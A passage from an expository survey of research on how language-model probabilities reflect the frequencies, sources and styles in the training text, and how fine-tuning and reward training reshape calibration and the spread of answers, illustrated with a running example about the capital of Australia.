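The last two rows assume that each source is right about Turkey as often as about Australia. A correct sentence about Turkey raises Canberra's probability only a little, because forums are also right more than half the time. A mistake almost rules out an encyclopedia as the source, so a model that matched this corpus would be more likely to name Sydney after a text that called Istanbul the capital of Turkey.

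In this example, the prompt can move the probability of Canberra only between 0.55 and 0.99, the figures for the two sources. Document weights, by contrast, are fixed before or during training and are the same for every prompt.

A neural network contains no list of sources, and it need not compute its predictions in two steps. Experiments are needed to determine whether its answers still shift in this way.

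### Labelled and inferred sources

The most direct test is to tell the model where each document came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website in front of every document for the first 90 percent of training. They computed the loss only on the document's own tokens. They left the names out for the last 10 percent, because a model that had always seen them did much worse on prompts without a website name.

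A model with 1.6 billion parameters answered 54.7 percent of common-sense questions correctly when no website name came before them. Adding the name of a trivia site, FactMonster, raised this to 60.9 percent, while adding that of a message board on 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6 percent. FactMonster's name also gave the best scores on three other tests. Its advantage may come partly from the site's format, not just its accuracy, since trivia pages are full of short questions and answers.

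Invented website names suited to each test raised the average score over ten tests from 56.7 to 57.2 percent for a model trained with website names. The invented names made almost no difference to an ordinary model trained without names (55.7 and 55.8 percent). Gao and colleagues trained each model once, so differences of half a point are weak evidence. Wikipedia's name made both models' text less offensive, and the ordinary model could have learned that association only from names that happen to appear inside documents.

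They also replaced the names with meaningless codes and concluded that the labels work mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Results from later experiments partly conflict on which groupings help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that website addresses sped up learning, while labels for quality or topic had no noticeable effect. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores worked as well as addresses once they were fine-grained enough, but that using both gave no further gain. A label can help prediction only if it separates documents that continue differently, so a coarse one may add little information beyond the text.

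Most training text carries no label, so a model has to infer the source. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that models infer a persona, which is a cluster of agents with shared features, rather than a single source. They treat the corpus as the work of many agents, such as the BBC or a conspiracy website, and suppose that agents who tend to be accurate also share features such as a formal style. In the equation above, the model would sum over personas, and a truthful persona could supply an answer on a subject that its best-known members never wrote about.

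Joshi and colleagues used *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best model its developers tried, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, as one would expect if they reproduced popular errors more faithfully, although Joshi and colleagues cite later work in which truthfulness rose again in still larger models.

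Their own experiments used Alpaca, a model already trained to follow instructions. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors, taken after the question but before the answer, to predict whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached about 65 percent, above chance but far from reliable. They then trained Alpaca further on true answers to four fifths of the questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, an automatic judge rated 74 percent of the answers truthful, up from 39 percent. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 10 percent. Human raters gave lower figures but saw the same pattern.

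The training questions supplied no facts that would help with the test questions, so the extra training probably changed which persona the model drew on. Training on a fifth of the questions worked as well as training on four fifths, which also suggests that the model was selecting among answers it already had. But many questions in the set contain a false assumption, so "no" is often right, and a model could improve by learning to answer "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, a gain within the margin of error.

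Joshi and colleagues got firmer evidence about the role of the training text from a small artificial corpus. They invented arithmetic operators, each with a true and a false meaning, so "3 op 2" might be 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Labelled agents wrote equations, some using the true meaning at least 80 percent of the time and others at most 20 percent. When the accurate agents were accurate about every operator, a small transformer predicted that an accurate agent would also be accurate about an operator it had never used. When each agent was accurate about different operators, there was no generally accurate group to learn, and the model's predictions for a new operator followed whichever agent looked most similar.

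### Equal numbers, unequal influence

In these experiments, the prompt determines which group of documents the model's answer reflects. One group can also influence the answer to a neutral prompt more than another, even when the groups are the same size.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, such as two birthplaces and two universities. For each person, five short biographies in one style gave one set, and five in another style gave the other. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 further on these biographies, then compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain sentences stating each version. A model that matched the frequencies would give both versions the same probability, so each should be the more probable one about half the time.

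| Comparison | How often the first style's version came out ahead |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

When Li and colleagues wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the model still favored the newspaper version over the novel version 64.8 percent of the time. So, unlike in the encyclopedia example, the result doesn't come from the prompt picking out documents in its own style.

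The score records which of the two probabilities is higher, but not by how much. If a model gave every newspaper fact a probability of 0.51 and every conflicting fact 0.49, newspapers would score 100 percent. A score of 64 percent is therefore compatible with probabilities close to even, and the study doesn't report the probabilities.

Li and colleagues think that the preference reflects how well each style agreed with the rest of the training text. They tested this by placing the name of one of two made-up newspapers before each biography. For one group of people, further biographies without a newspaper's name supported the two newspapers' versions in ratios from 5:5 to 9:1. For a second group, each newspaper supplied one biography of each person, and no other text supported either version. At 5:5 the model had no preference between the newspapers on the second group. As the ratio rose,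 it increasingly favoured the newspaper whose versions had more support in the first group.

The same method reversed the preference for newspaper style. The preference disappeared with balanced support, and at 9:1 in favour of novels, the model preferred the novel version. The model's internal vectors separated the two groups of newspapers when the newspaper's name came before the biography, but not when it came after. This fits next-token training, because a name at the end can't help predict the words before it.

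Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a related effect in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and trained the model on questions about those people, along with definitions such as "xyz means Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and definitions with the other never did.

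In a second stage, the model trained only on new definitions, some with each tag. It later answered questions about the new names better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The loss on the definitions was almost identical for both tags, so the model had learned both kinds of sentence about equally well as strings of tokens. But the definitions with the reliable tag had more effect on its predictions elsewhere. The count formula doesn't capture this difference, because it treats a definition and a question as separate contexts.

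The effect was small. It became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with model size and with the tag's reliability in the first stage. On a more direct question, which asked for the person's name, definitions with a tag the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. Like Li and colleagues, they used artificial text and a short period of extra training, so neither study shows how much source reliability matters over a whole corpus.

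### Two biographies for one person

A model trained on two conflicting answers could keep both or replace one with the other. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for the answers inside four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each model further on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Of these people, 1,000 had one biography and 1,000 had two that disagreed about one fact, either the person's university or employer. They also trained a second copy of each model on the same text without the contradicting biographies.

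The researchers then measured what the network would predict if it stopped at each layer. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the uncertainty of both copies fell together through the middle layers. From layer 40 onwards, it kept falling towards zero in the copy without contradictions but rose again towards 1 in the other, as some probability moved to the competing answer. If the scale is in bits, 1 is the uncertainty of an even split between two options, which is the split expected from the counts for a person with one biography of each kind. The other three models behaved similarly.

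Both answers therefore seem to remain in the model after training. Pham and colleagues found no single mechanism that handled every conflict and suggest that separate parts of the network encode each fact. They could often make a model switch answers by replacing the internal values of one attention layer, which gathers information from earlier tokens, with those from the copy trained without contradictions. With the best layer, this worked in 21 to 67 percent of cases for the invented people, depending on the model. The range was 14 to 43 percent for a collection of real facts, some of them disputed or out of date, although the researchers had written one side of each of those contradictions themselves.

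Joshi and colleagues found similar evidence in their arithmetic experiment. Classifiers could read both the true and the false result from the small network's internal vectors, whichever agent had supposedly written the equation. The agent's label determined which result the network produced.

### Correct and incorrect solutions

Neither experiment shows what a model does when the competing answers differ in kind, such as a right answer and a slip. Krestnikov (2026) designed a corpus for this case in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. His study is a single-author preprint, and he rewrote it after his own control experiments undermined several of its original claims.

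Krestnikov trained models from scratch on two versions of a corpus of 5,000 mathematical problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice in the same format, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solution contains a random error. In the other, a single false rule produces all the errors for a given type of problem, for example that a(b + c) equals ab + c. Krestnikov then compared the probabilities the models gave to the correct and wrong solutions.

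#### Why comparing pairs is misleading

The usual test compares the correct solution with one wrong solution and counts how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. Suppose a problem allows 12 different random errors, and a model has learned that solutions are right half the time but not which error the corpus contains for this problem. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/12, or about 0.04. The correct solution then wins every comparison and has 92 percent of the pair's combined probability, even though the model is equally likely to write a right or a wrong solution.

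Krestnikov instead adds up the probabilities of every error that his program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(errorᵢ)).

In the example, this gives 0.5/(0.5 + 12 × 0.0417) = 50 percent. A model that has memorized the error in the corpus gives it probability 0.5 and every other error zero, so it also scores 50 percent. Any model that matches the corpus frequencies gets this score, regardless of how many forms the error can take or how the model divides probability among them. A higher score means that the model gives the correct solution more probability than its share of the corpus.

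#### Results

The table gives averages over four training runs. The problems with random errors had 12 possible errors on average, and the false rule allowed only one.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won by the correct solution | Random errors: share against the one error in the corpus | Random errors: share against all possible errors | False rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
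| 12 million | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a 59.0 percent share against random errors. This is a real excess over 50 percent, but a third of the excess implied by the 77.6 percent figure. In a second corpus, where each problem text is either right or wrong, the share was 59.4 percent.

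The smaller models scored below 50, but this doesn't mean they favoured wrong solutions. Krestnikov trained models of the same sizes on a similar corpus with no errors in it. The correct solution's share was 99.7 percent in the largest model but only 64.1 percent in the smallest, which gave over a third to errors that were not in its corpus. This smoothing hides any preference a small model might have.

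No model favoured the correct solution over the one that followed the false rule. Some scores were a little below 50 percent because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and a shorter string's probability is the product of fewer factors. On problems whose solutions were of equal length, the 86-million-parameter model scored 49.3 percent. The model had learned both systems of algebra and divided its probability between them in the same proportions as in the corpus.

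A model could still produce 59 percent without any preference, because the share counts only errors on the program's list. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of exactly 0.5, as the frequencies require, but puts 0.15 on garbled solutions that the program could never have written. The listed errors then have 0.35, and the correct solution's share is 0.5/0.85, or 59 percent. This can happen more easily with random errors than with a fixed rule, because a model that can't predict the error has to spread its guesses. Krestnikov concedes that his clean models don't rule out a bias in models trained on contradictions.

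#### Claims he withdrew

Krestnikov first thought that models favour truth because a correct system can be compressed into less information than a collection of unrelated errors. If so, adding false rules should help the correct answer. The correct solution won 47 percent of pairs with one false rule and 79 percent with two, chosen at random for each problem. But its share against all the false solutions together was 47.9 percent with one rule and 47.8 percent with two. The increase in pairs won came entirely from dividing the wrong answers into two forms.

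He also tried false rules that required the model to store between 1 and 64 constants. As the number of constants grew, the share against the error in the corpus rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent, but the share against all possible errors fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent. He now treats compression as the motive for the experiments, not as something they measured.

The 55.6 percent is an exception to the result for consistent rules, since a rule with one constant is as consistent as a rule can be. The rule makes only the first multiplication wrong and leaves the later steps correct. Krestnikov does not know why the correct solution had a share above half against this rule but not against the others.

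### When false statements are the majority

Varying the ratio of right to wrong statements tests frequency matching better than an even split, where a model could reach 50 percent by failing to tell the two apart. Krestnikov trained models of 86 million parameters on corpora with one, two or four random errors for each correct solution. With K wrong solutions for each correct one, frequency matching gives the correct solution a share of 1/(K + 1).

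| Errors per correct solution | Share from frequency matching | Measured share | Errors that one correct solution outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 2.3 |

The last column converts the results into weights for the count formula. With four errors per problem, the model behaved as if each correct solution counted 2.3 times as much as an error. Among problems with solutions of equal length, the weights are smaller, at 1.3, 1.4 and 1.8. Krestnikov ran each condition only twice and concludes that the advantage doesn't shrink as the number of errors per problem increases, without claiming that it grows.

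The model still followed the ratio, since its share of correct solutions fell from 56 to 36 percent as errors became more common. With two errors per problem, it was more likely to give a wrong solution than a right one. But the wrong solutions took about eight different forms on average, so a program that always chose the most probable continuation might still find the correct one.

When the errors follow one rule, the model usually favours whichever rule is more common in the text. The smallest models gave the false rule a higher probability than the correct one in 72 percent of pairs when it appeared in 60 percent of the text, and in 90 percent of pairs when it appeared in 80 percent. These figures are shares of pairs, not probabilities, so a model that matched the frequencies perfectly would favour the false rule in every pair once it passed 50 percent of the text.

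Other recent studies changed the number of conflicting statements that existing models trained on. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) continued the training of three models on 40 sentences per invented person, and varied in five steps how often two competing candidates occurred with the same keyword. In all nine runs, the model's preference moved towards the candidate that occurred more often with the keyword. Over the full range of frequencies, the size of the shift varied tenfold, from 0.054 for a Llama model to 0.531 for a Ministral model. The direction agrees with frequency matching, but the same change in a corpus can affect some models much more than others.

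*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 40 false facts, varying the number of documents per fact. The model's rate of belief in them was 8 percent after one document per fact, 28 percent after 100 and 32 percent after 500. The simplest version of the count formula gives a false fact a rate of n/(n + N), where n is the number of new documents and N is the number of old statements of the truth. To match the measured rates, N would have to be about 12 for one document, 260 for 100 and 1,060 for 500, so no single value fits all three.

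The order and repetition of the documents may explain this. The new documents came last, and late text has more influence than the count formula gives it, so one new document would count for more than one old statement. The 500 documents also repeat one claim within a short period of training, so later copies may add little that the model could apply to a new question. Finally, the rate of belief need not follow the formula, because it is not the probability of a particular next token.

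### Errors that follow a pattern

In the experiments with solutions, random errors lost probability, but errors from one rule did not. To test whether predictability was the reason, Krestnikov kept the list of possible errors fixed and changed how they were assigned to problems. In one corpus, the error for each problem was chosen at random. In another, each wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets, determined by the last digit of a number in the problem. A model could learn to predict this error from the problem, just as it could learn to calculate the right answer.

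He trained larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, on these corpora and tested them on new problems. The table gives the correct solution's share against the possible errors, among solutions of equal length. A model that matched the frequencies would score between 50 and 51.3.

| How the corpus chose the error | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
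| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One rule for all problems | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By one digit of the problem | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

The order is the same at every model size, and the figures barely change as the number of parameters increases sevenfold. When the choice of error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was between 47.6 and 49.2 percent. When it depended on every number in the problem, through a rule no model learned, the share returned to the level for random errors.

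Shares below 50 percent are weak evidence that the models favoured the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution had a 64 percent share when compared only with the error that the digit selected. By a rough calculation, it had 43 percent of the counted probability, the selected error about 24 percent, and other errors on the list about 33 percent. A model that had fully learned the pattern would give those other errors almost nothing. The models may just have been less certain of the correct answer, but Krestnikov cannot tell because he saved only the ratios. The two corpora also contained different problems, and he ran the billion-parameter models only twice.

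He draws no conclusions about commercial models, and outside his tests on ordinary text the corpora are all mathematical. Only one of those tests gave a clear result. It used Wikipedia paragraphs with consistent substitutions, such as "Japan" for every "France" and "Tokyo" for every "Paris". The models preferred the correct paragraph in 46 to 49 percent of pairs, so they did not favour the truth. Random substitutions produce too many different wrong versions for the errors to reinforce one another.

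### Reporting the split or favouring what is regular

A model trained on contradictory documents may reproduce the split among them, or it may favour whichever answer fits a wider pattern. These two possibilities predict the same result for a false rule that everyone applies in the same way, since such a rule is as regular as the truth. They differ on scattered errors, where the evidence weakly suggests that the model favours the answer that fits the pattern. That answer gets a share of 55 to 59 percent where the counts give 50, though part of the excess may be due to probability outside the list.

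It is also unclear how far the advantage of correct solutions applies to facts. A model can work out the product of two numbers, but it can't work out from the words "The capital of Australia is" that the answer is Canberra. The wrong answer may even be more regular than the right one. People who get a capital wrong often name the country's largest or best-known city, such as Istanbul for Turkey or Sydney for Australia, and a model can learn that rule. Krestnikov's results suggest that such an error would keep its full share, while an unsystematic error would lose some.

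Facts have connections that a false answer lacks. Australia's parliament sits in Canberra, so documents about politics fit the true answer better than a false one. In a further experiment, Krestnikov added steps that checked the problems' results against each other, so that a false rule led to contradictions. The correct solution then won 61 to 71 percent of pairs, compared with 47 to 51 percent without the checks. He did not measure the correct solution's share against all possible errors, so this test, like the others based on pairs, may overstate the effect.

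The advantage is modest in the invented corpus. If the single mention of Melbourne is a scattered error and the three mentions of Sydney follow a rule, then at 59 to 41 the mention of Melbourne counts about 0.7 times as much as a correct statement. The weighted counts of 6, 3 and 0.7 give Canberra 0.62, Sydney 0.31 and Melbourne 0.07, instead of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. By comparison, changing the style of the prompt in the example with encyclopedias and forums moved Canberra from 0.58 to 0.93.

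## What post-training does to the corpus frequencies

The probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for the three cities are predictions about a base model. When ChatGPT is asked for the capital of Australia, the answer comes from a model that has had further training, usually in two stages. Each stage has its own target, which can differ from the frequencies in the original corpus.

### Fine-tuning on example answers

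In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on instructions paired with example answers. The loss is still cross-entropy, so the count formula still gives the minimum, but the counts come from a much smaller corpus. Wagner and Abend point out that this corpus need not resemble the original one, because its makers included only helpful responses. If 20 examples ask for the capital of Australia and all 20 answer "Canberra", the loss is lowest when "Canberra" has a probability of 1 after that question. These counts don't include the three mentions of Sydney in the forum thread.

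None of the 20 examples contains the bare words "The capital of Australia is". The probabilities after those words change only because the model uses the same parameters for them as for the examples. Such effects can extend to unrelated questions, as when Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on true answers to some questions and it became more truthful about others. Fine-tuning leads to a single answer here only because the examples agree. If 60% of them gave one answer, 30% another and 10% a third, the model would learn those proportions.

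### Training on a reward

In the second stage, developers give whole answers a score, the reward, and adjust the model to raise its average reward. The score often comes from a separate network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. With this objective alone, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the earlier model.

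Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, write out this objective. Let q₀(y) be the earlier model's probability for answer y, q(y) the new model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training maximises

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y)/q₀(y)),

where the second sum is a KL divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum is at

q*(y) = q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

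which is the earlier probability times the exponential of the reward over β, divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, substitute q* into the objective, which becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence from q to q*. Z doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals q*.

Suppose the earlier model matches the invented corpus, and the reward is 1 for Canberra and 0 for the other two cities.

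| Penalty strength β | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Sydney remains three times as probable as Melbourne throughout. Post-training multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), so answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the corpus. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward.

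The reward reflects which answers raters like, and those answers may be false. If the reward were 1 for Sydney and 0 for the other answers, a β of 0.5 would give Sydney a probability of 0.76 and Canberra 0.21.

The penalty does little to preserve rare answers, because it is the reversed KL divergence, which gives no weight to answers the new model never produces. At β = 0.5, the objective is 0.600 for the earlier model, 0.788 at the optimum and 0.745 for a model that always answers Canberra. Dropping Sydney and Melbourne lowers the objective by only 0.043 from the optimum.

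In practice, reward training usually starts from the fine-tuned model rather than the base model and stops before reaching the optimum. The formula shows which way training pushes the probabilities, but calculating a chat model's probabilities from it requires knowing the reward.

Yuan and colleagues show that if the earlier model already matches how people answer, any reward that differs between answers moves it away, even a reward based on human preferences. In the example with β = 1, rewarding Canberra raises the expected loss on new statements by 0.109 nats, and a reward of −1 for Canberra, with 0 for the others, raises it by 0.123 nats.

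In one experiment, Qwen and Llama models were trained on answers from online forums where people had both written the answers and voted on them. One version counted all answers to a question equally, and others gave more weight to popular or unpopular answers. The stronger the weighting, in either direction, the less probability the models gave to unseen human answers. Shuffling the weights at random among the answers lowered that probability at least as much, so the cause was the unequal weighting, whichever answers it favoured.

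Yuan and colleagues found a similar loss with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward network. When they applied DPO to a model they had already fitted to the human answers, it improved the model's agreement with people's preferences but moved the model further from what people had written.

### Three numbers for one coin

The three meanings of a probability can give very different values for the same event. Suppose a coin lands heads 30 percent of the time, but people describing coin tosses write "heads" 70 percent of the time. The probability of heads is then 0.7 as a frequency in writing, 0.3 as the true chance, and 0 as the best single guess, since that guess is tails. A program that guessed "heads" 70 percent of the time would be right on 42 percent of tosses. Guessing "heads" 30 percent of the time would raise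 this to 58 percent, and always guessing "tails" would raise it to 70 percent.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, compared the probabilities that several small open models gave to "heads" and "tails" after 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. When they added the coin's chance of heads to the prompt, the base models still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 percent, whatever the stated chance. The result barely changed with size in the Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

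Post-trained versions did somewhat better, especially when the stated chance was 0 or 100 percent. At those extremes, the true chance and the best guess are the same number, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two the models were giving. Including examples in the prompt helped more than stating the odds. With as few as three earlier tosses, the Llama model's probabilities moved much closer to the coin's true chance, though they still didn't match it with 100.

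The base models' preference fits frequency matching, but the experiment compares the models with coins, not with counts from their corpora. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) provides indirect support by citing an earlier finding that over 80 percent of the sequences people make up to imitate coin tosses start with heads. The same study told chat models to flip a coin, and Llama 3 answered "heads" in all 660 flips at sampling temperatures from 0 to 1, though temperatures below 1 exaggerate a model's preferences. If the frequency of heads in the corpus was about 80 percent, Llama 3 went well beyond it.

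A prompt that asks for a prediction makes the results harder to interpret. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models up to 100 coin tosses, one at a time, and asked them to predict the next. It compared the probability they gave to heads with the best estimate of the coin's chance of heads, which is about 0.75 after 75 heads in 100 tosses. Larger models often gave probabilities closer to 0 or 1. This is overconfident as an estimate of the chance, but it is the best policy for a model that has to guess.

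### Calibration before and after

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that post-training had worsened the model's calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the comparison on base and post-trained versions of six newer open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and measured the average gap between the probability a model gave an answer option and how often options with that probability were correct.

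| Average over six models | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 6.2 points | 0.153 |
| Post-trained, without chat format | 71.8% | 19.3 points | 0.217 |
| Post-trained, with chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 points | 0.232 |

The post-trained models chose the right option more often but gave worse probabilities, and their Brier penalty, a proper scoring rule, rose. The loss of calibration varied widely between models. With the chat format, calibration error rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 6.2 to 42.1 for the smallest Gemma model.

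The chat format accounts for only 2.7 of the 15.8 points added, but it matters more when a model judges an answer already in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models' confidence in an answer was on average 15.8 points higher when the format presented it as their own than when it came from the user. The other two ways of measuring confidence showed larger differences.

A multiple-choice answer can be a single token, but a chatbot can write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 70 percent of a model's answers meant Paris, its confidence in Paris was 70 percent. Across four sets of questions, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models often weren't,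 and neither were base models that reasoned step by step first.

Their explanation extends the argument by Błasiok and colleagues that training with a proper loss removes easy improvements. When the model is overconfident in "Paris", lowering the probability of every "Paris" answer reduces cross-entropy, but only if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with "Paris". Step-by-step reasoning makes this harder to tell. Reward training doesn't push the model towards calibration in this way, because its objective isn't the loss on text people wrote.

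Wagner and Abend think such results are to be expected, since a model meant to answer correctly should always give its best answer, however uncertain that answer is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which favours guessing. A tuned model's probabilities are then a poor guide to its uncertainty, but its internal vectors may still contain that information. *BaseCal* (2026) describes a method for recovering calibrated confidence from them.

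All these tests measure calibration against correct answers. A base model could be well calibrated on exam questions and still give Sydney a probability of 0.3 after the bare words "The capital of Australia is", because the corpus text that follows exam questions differs from the text that follows that phrase.

### Matching the spread of human answers

Surveys and psychology experiments are a closer analogue to corpus frequencies, because the target is how often people gave each answer. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) took their targets from seven datasets, mostly of human responses such as opinions and book preferences. They rescaled each model's probabilities over the allowed answers to sum to one, then calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target. This divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint, and is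 zero when they are equal. The table shows averages over the seven datasets.

| Model | Base | Standard post-training | Fine-tuned on varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.263 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.075 | 0.273 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.090 | 0.150 | 0.068 |

For scale, a model that always answered Canberra would have a divergence of 0.16 nats (0.24 bits) from the 60, 30 and 10 percent shares. Standard post-training increased the divergence in 20 of the 21 comparisons, all except Llama on random draws from an urn. Rescaling hides a weakness of the base models, which put only about half their probability on the allowed answers.

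The last column shows that further training does not have to narrow the answers. The researchers fine-tuned the base models with ordinary cross-entropy on data in which the same description leads to many different outputs, such as different people's replies. The training data included none of the test datasets. The average divergence was 0.069 whether fine-tuning started from the base models or the post-trained ones. The loss of spread was therefore reversible, and the choice of examples mattered more than the additional training itself.

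Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured how much probability models gave to each of nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason, but in the Qwen family they grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

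More predictable output can't be the whole cause. If post-training had only made the most likely answer even more likely, that answer would have matched people's responses as often as before, and it didn't. Binz and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned a Llama model, Centaur, on responses from the previous version of the collection. Centaur did better than its base model on new experiments, in line with Sorensen and colleagues' result.

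*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of whole distributions, gives a more favourable picture of post-training. It compared 13 pairs of models on how closely they predicted the share of people choosing each option. Post-training improved the predictions by up to 40 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than equal shares. The benefit shrank almost linearly as disagreement among people grew (a correlation of −0.942) and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8. Normalised entropy is the entropy divided by its largest possible value. For the three cities given as Australia's capital in the invented corpus, it is 0.898/1.099, or 0.82, which is close to the point where post-training stops helping.

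However, Hu and colleagues read the base models' token probabilities but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, because they did much better that way. A model can accurately state how people are divided even when its own probabilities are concentrated on one option. This probably explains part of the disagreement with Binz and colleagues, who used the probabilities themselves.

Post-training can also bring a model closer to the views of some groups by chance. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared four successive versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with three surveys. Post-training improved the match with the World Values Survey and worsened it with the other two. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning data happened to resemble the views of the World Values Survey's respondents.

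### What carries over to a chat model

Post-training still starts from what the model learned from the original corpus. Statements that the corpus doesn't contain in any form remain improbable unless the later examples supply them. The formula predicts that answers with equal rewards keep their old probability ratios, so among equally acceptable names for a character in a story, for example, the names favored by the corpus could remain the most common. The experiments above don't test this prediction in isolation.

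Testing whether a probability equals a share of the corpus requires a base model, preferably one with published training text, such as Olmo 3. If a chat model never answers Sydney in 100 attempts, that is weak evidence about how often its corpus names Sydney. In the example with β = 0.2, Sydney's probability is 0.003, so 100 attempts would probably produce no mention of it, although 30 percent of the statements name it. The calibration results show that removing the chat format doesn't restore the base model. Sorensen and colleagues note that many companies restrict access to their base models, so outsiders can't run this test on them.

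Repeated sampling can also reveal abilities in a base model that post-training has hidden. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares how often base and post-trained models succeed at the same tasks over many attempts. Post-training pushed success rates on individual tasks towards 0% or 100%. Given many attempts, the larger base models often solved more tasks at least once than their post-trained versions did. Among the smallest models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, the post-trained versions solved more, because post-training taught them basic skills they had lacked, such as writing correctly formatted calls to other programs.
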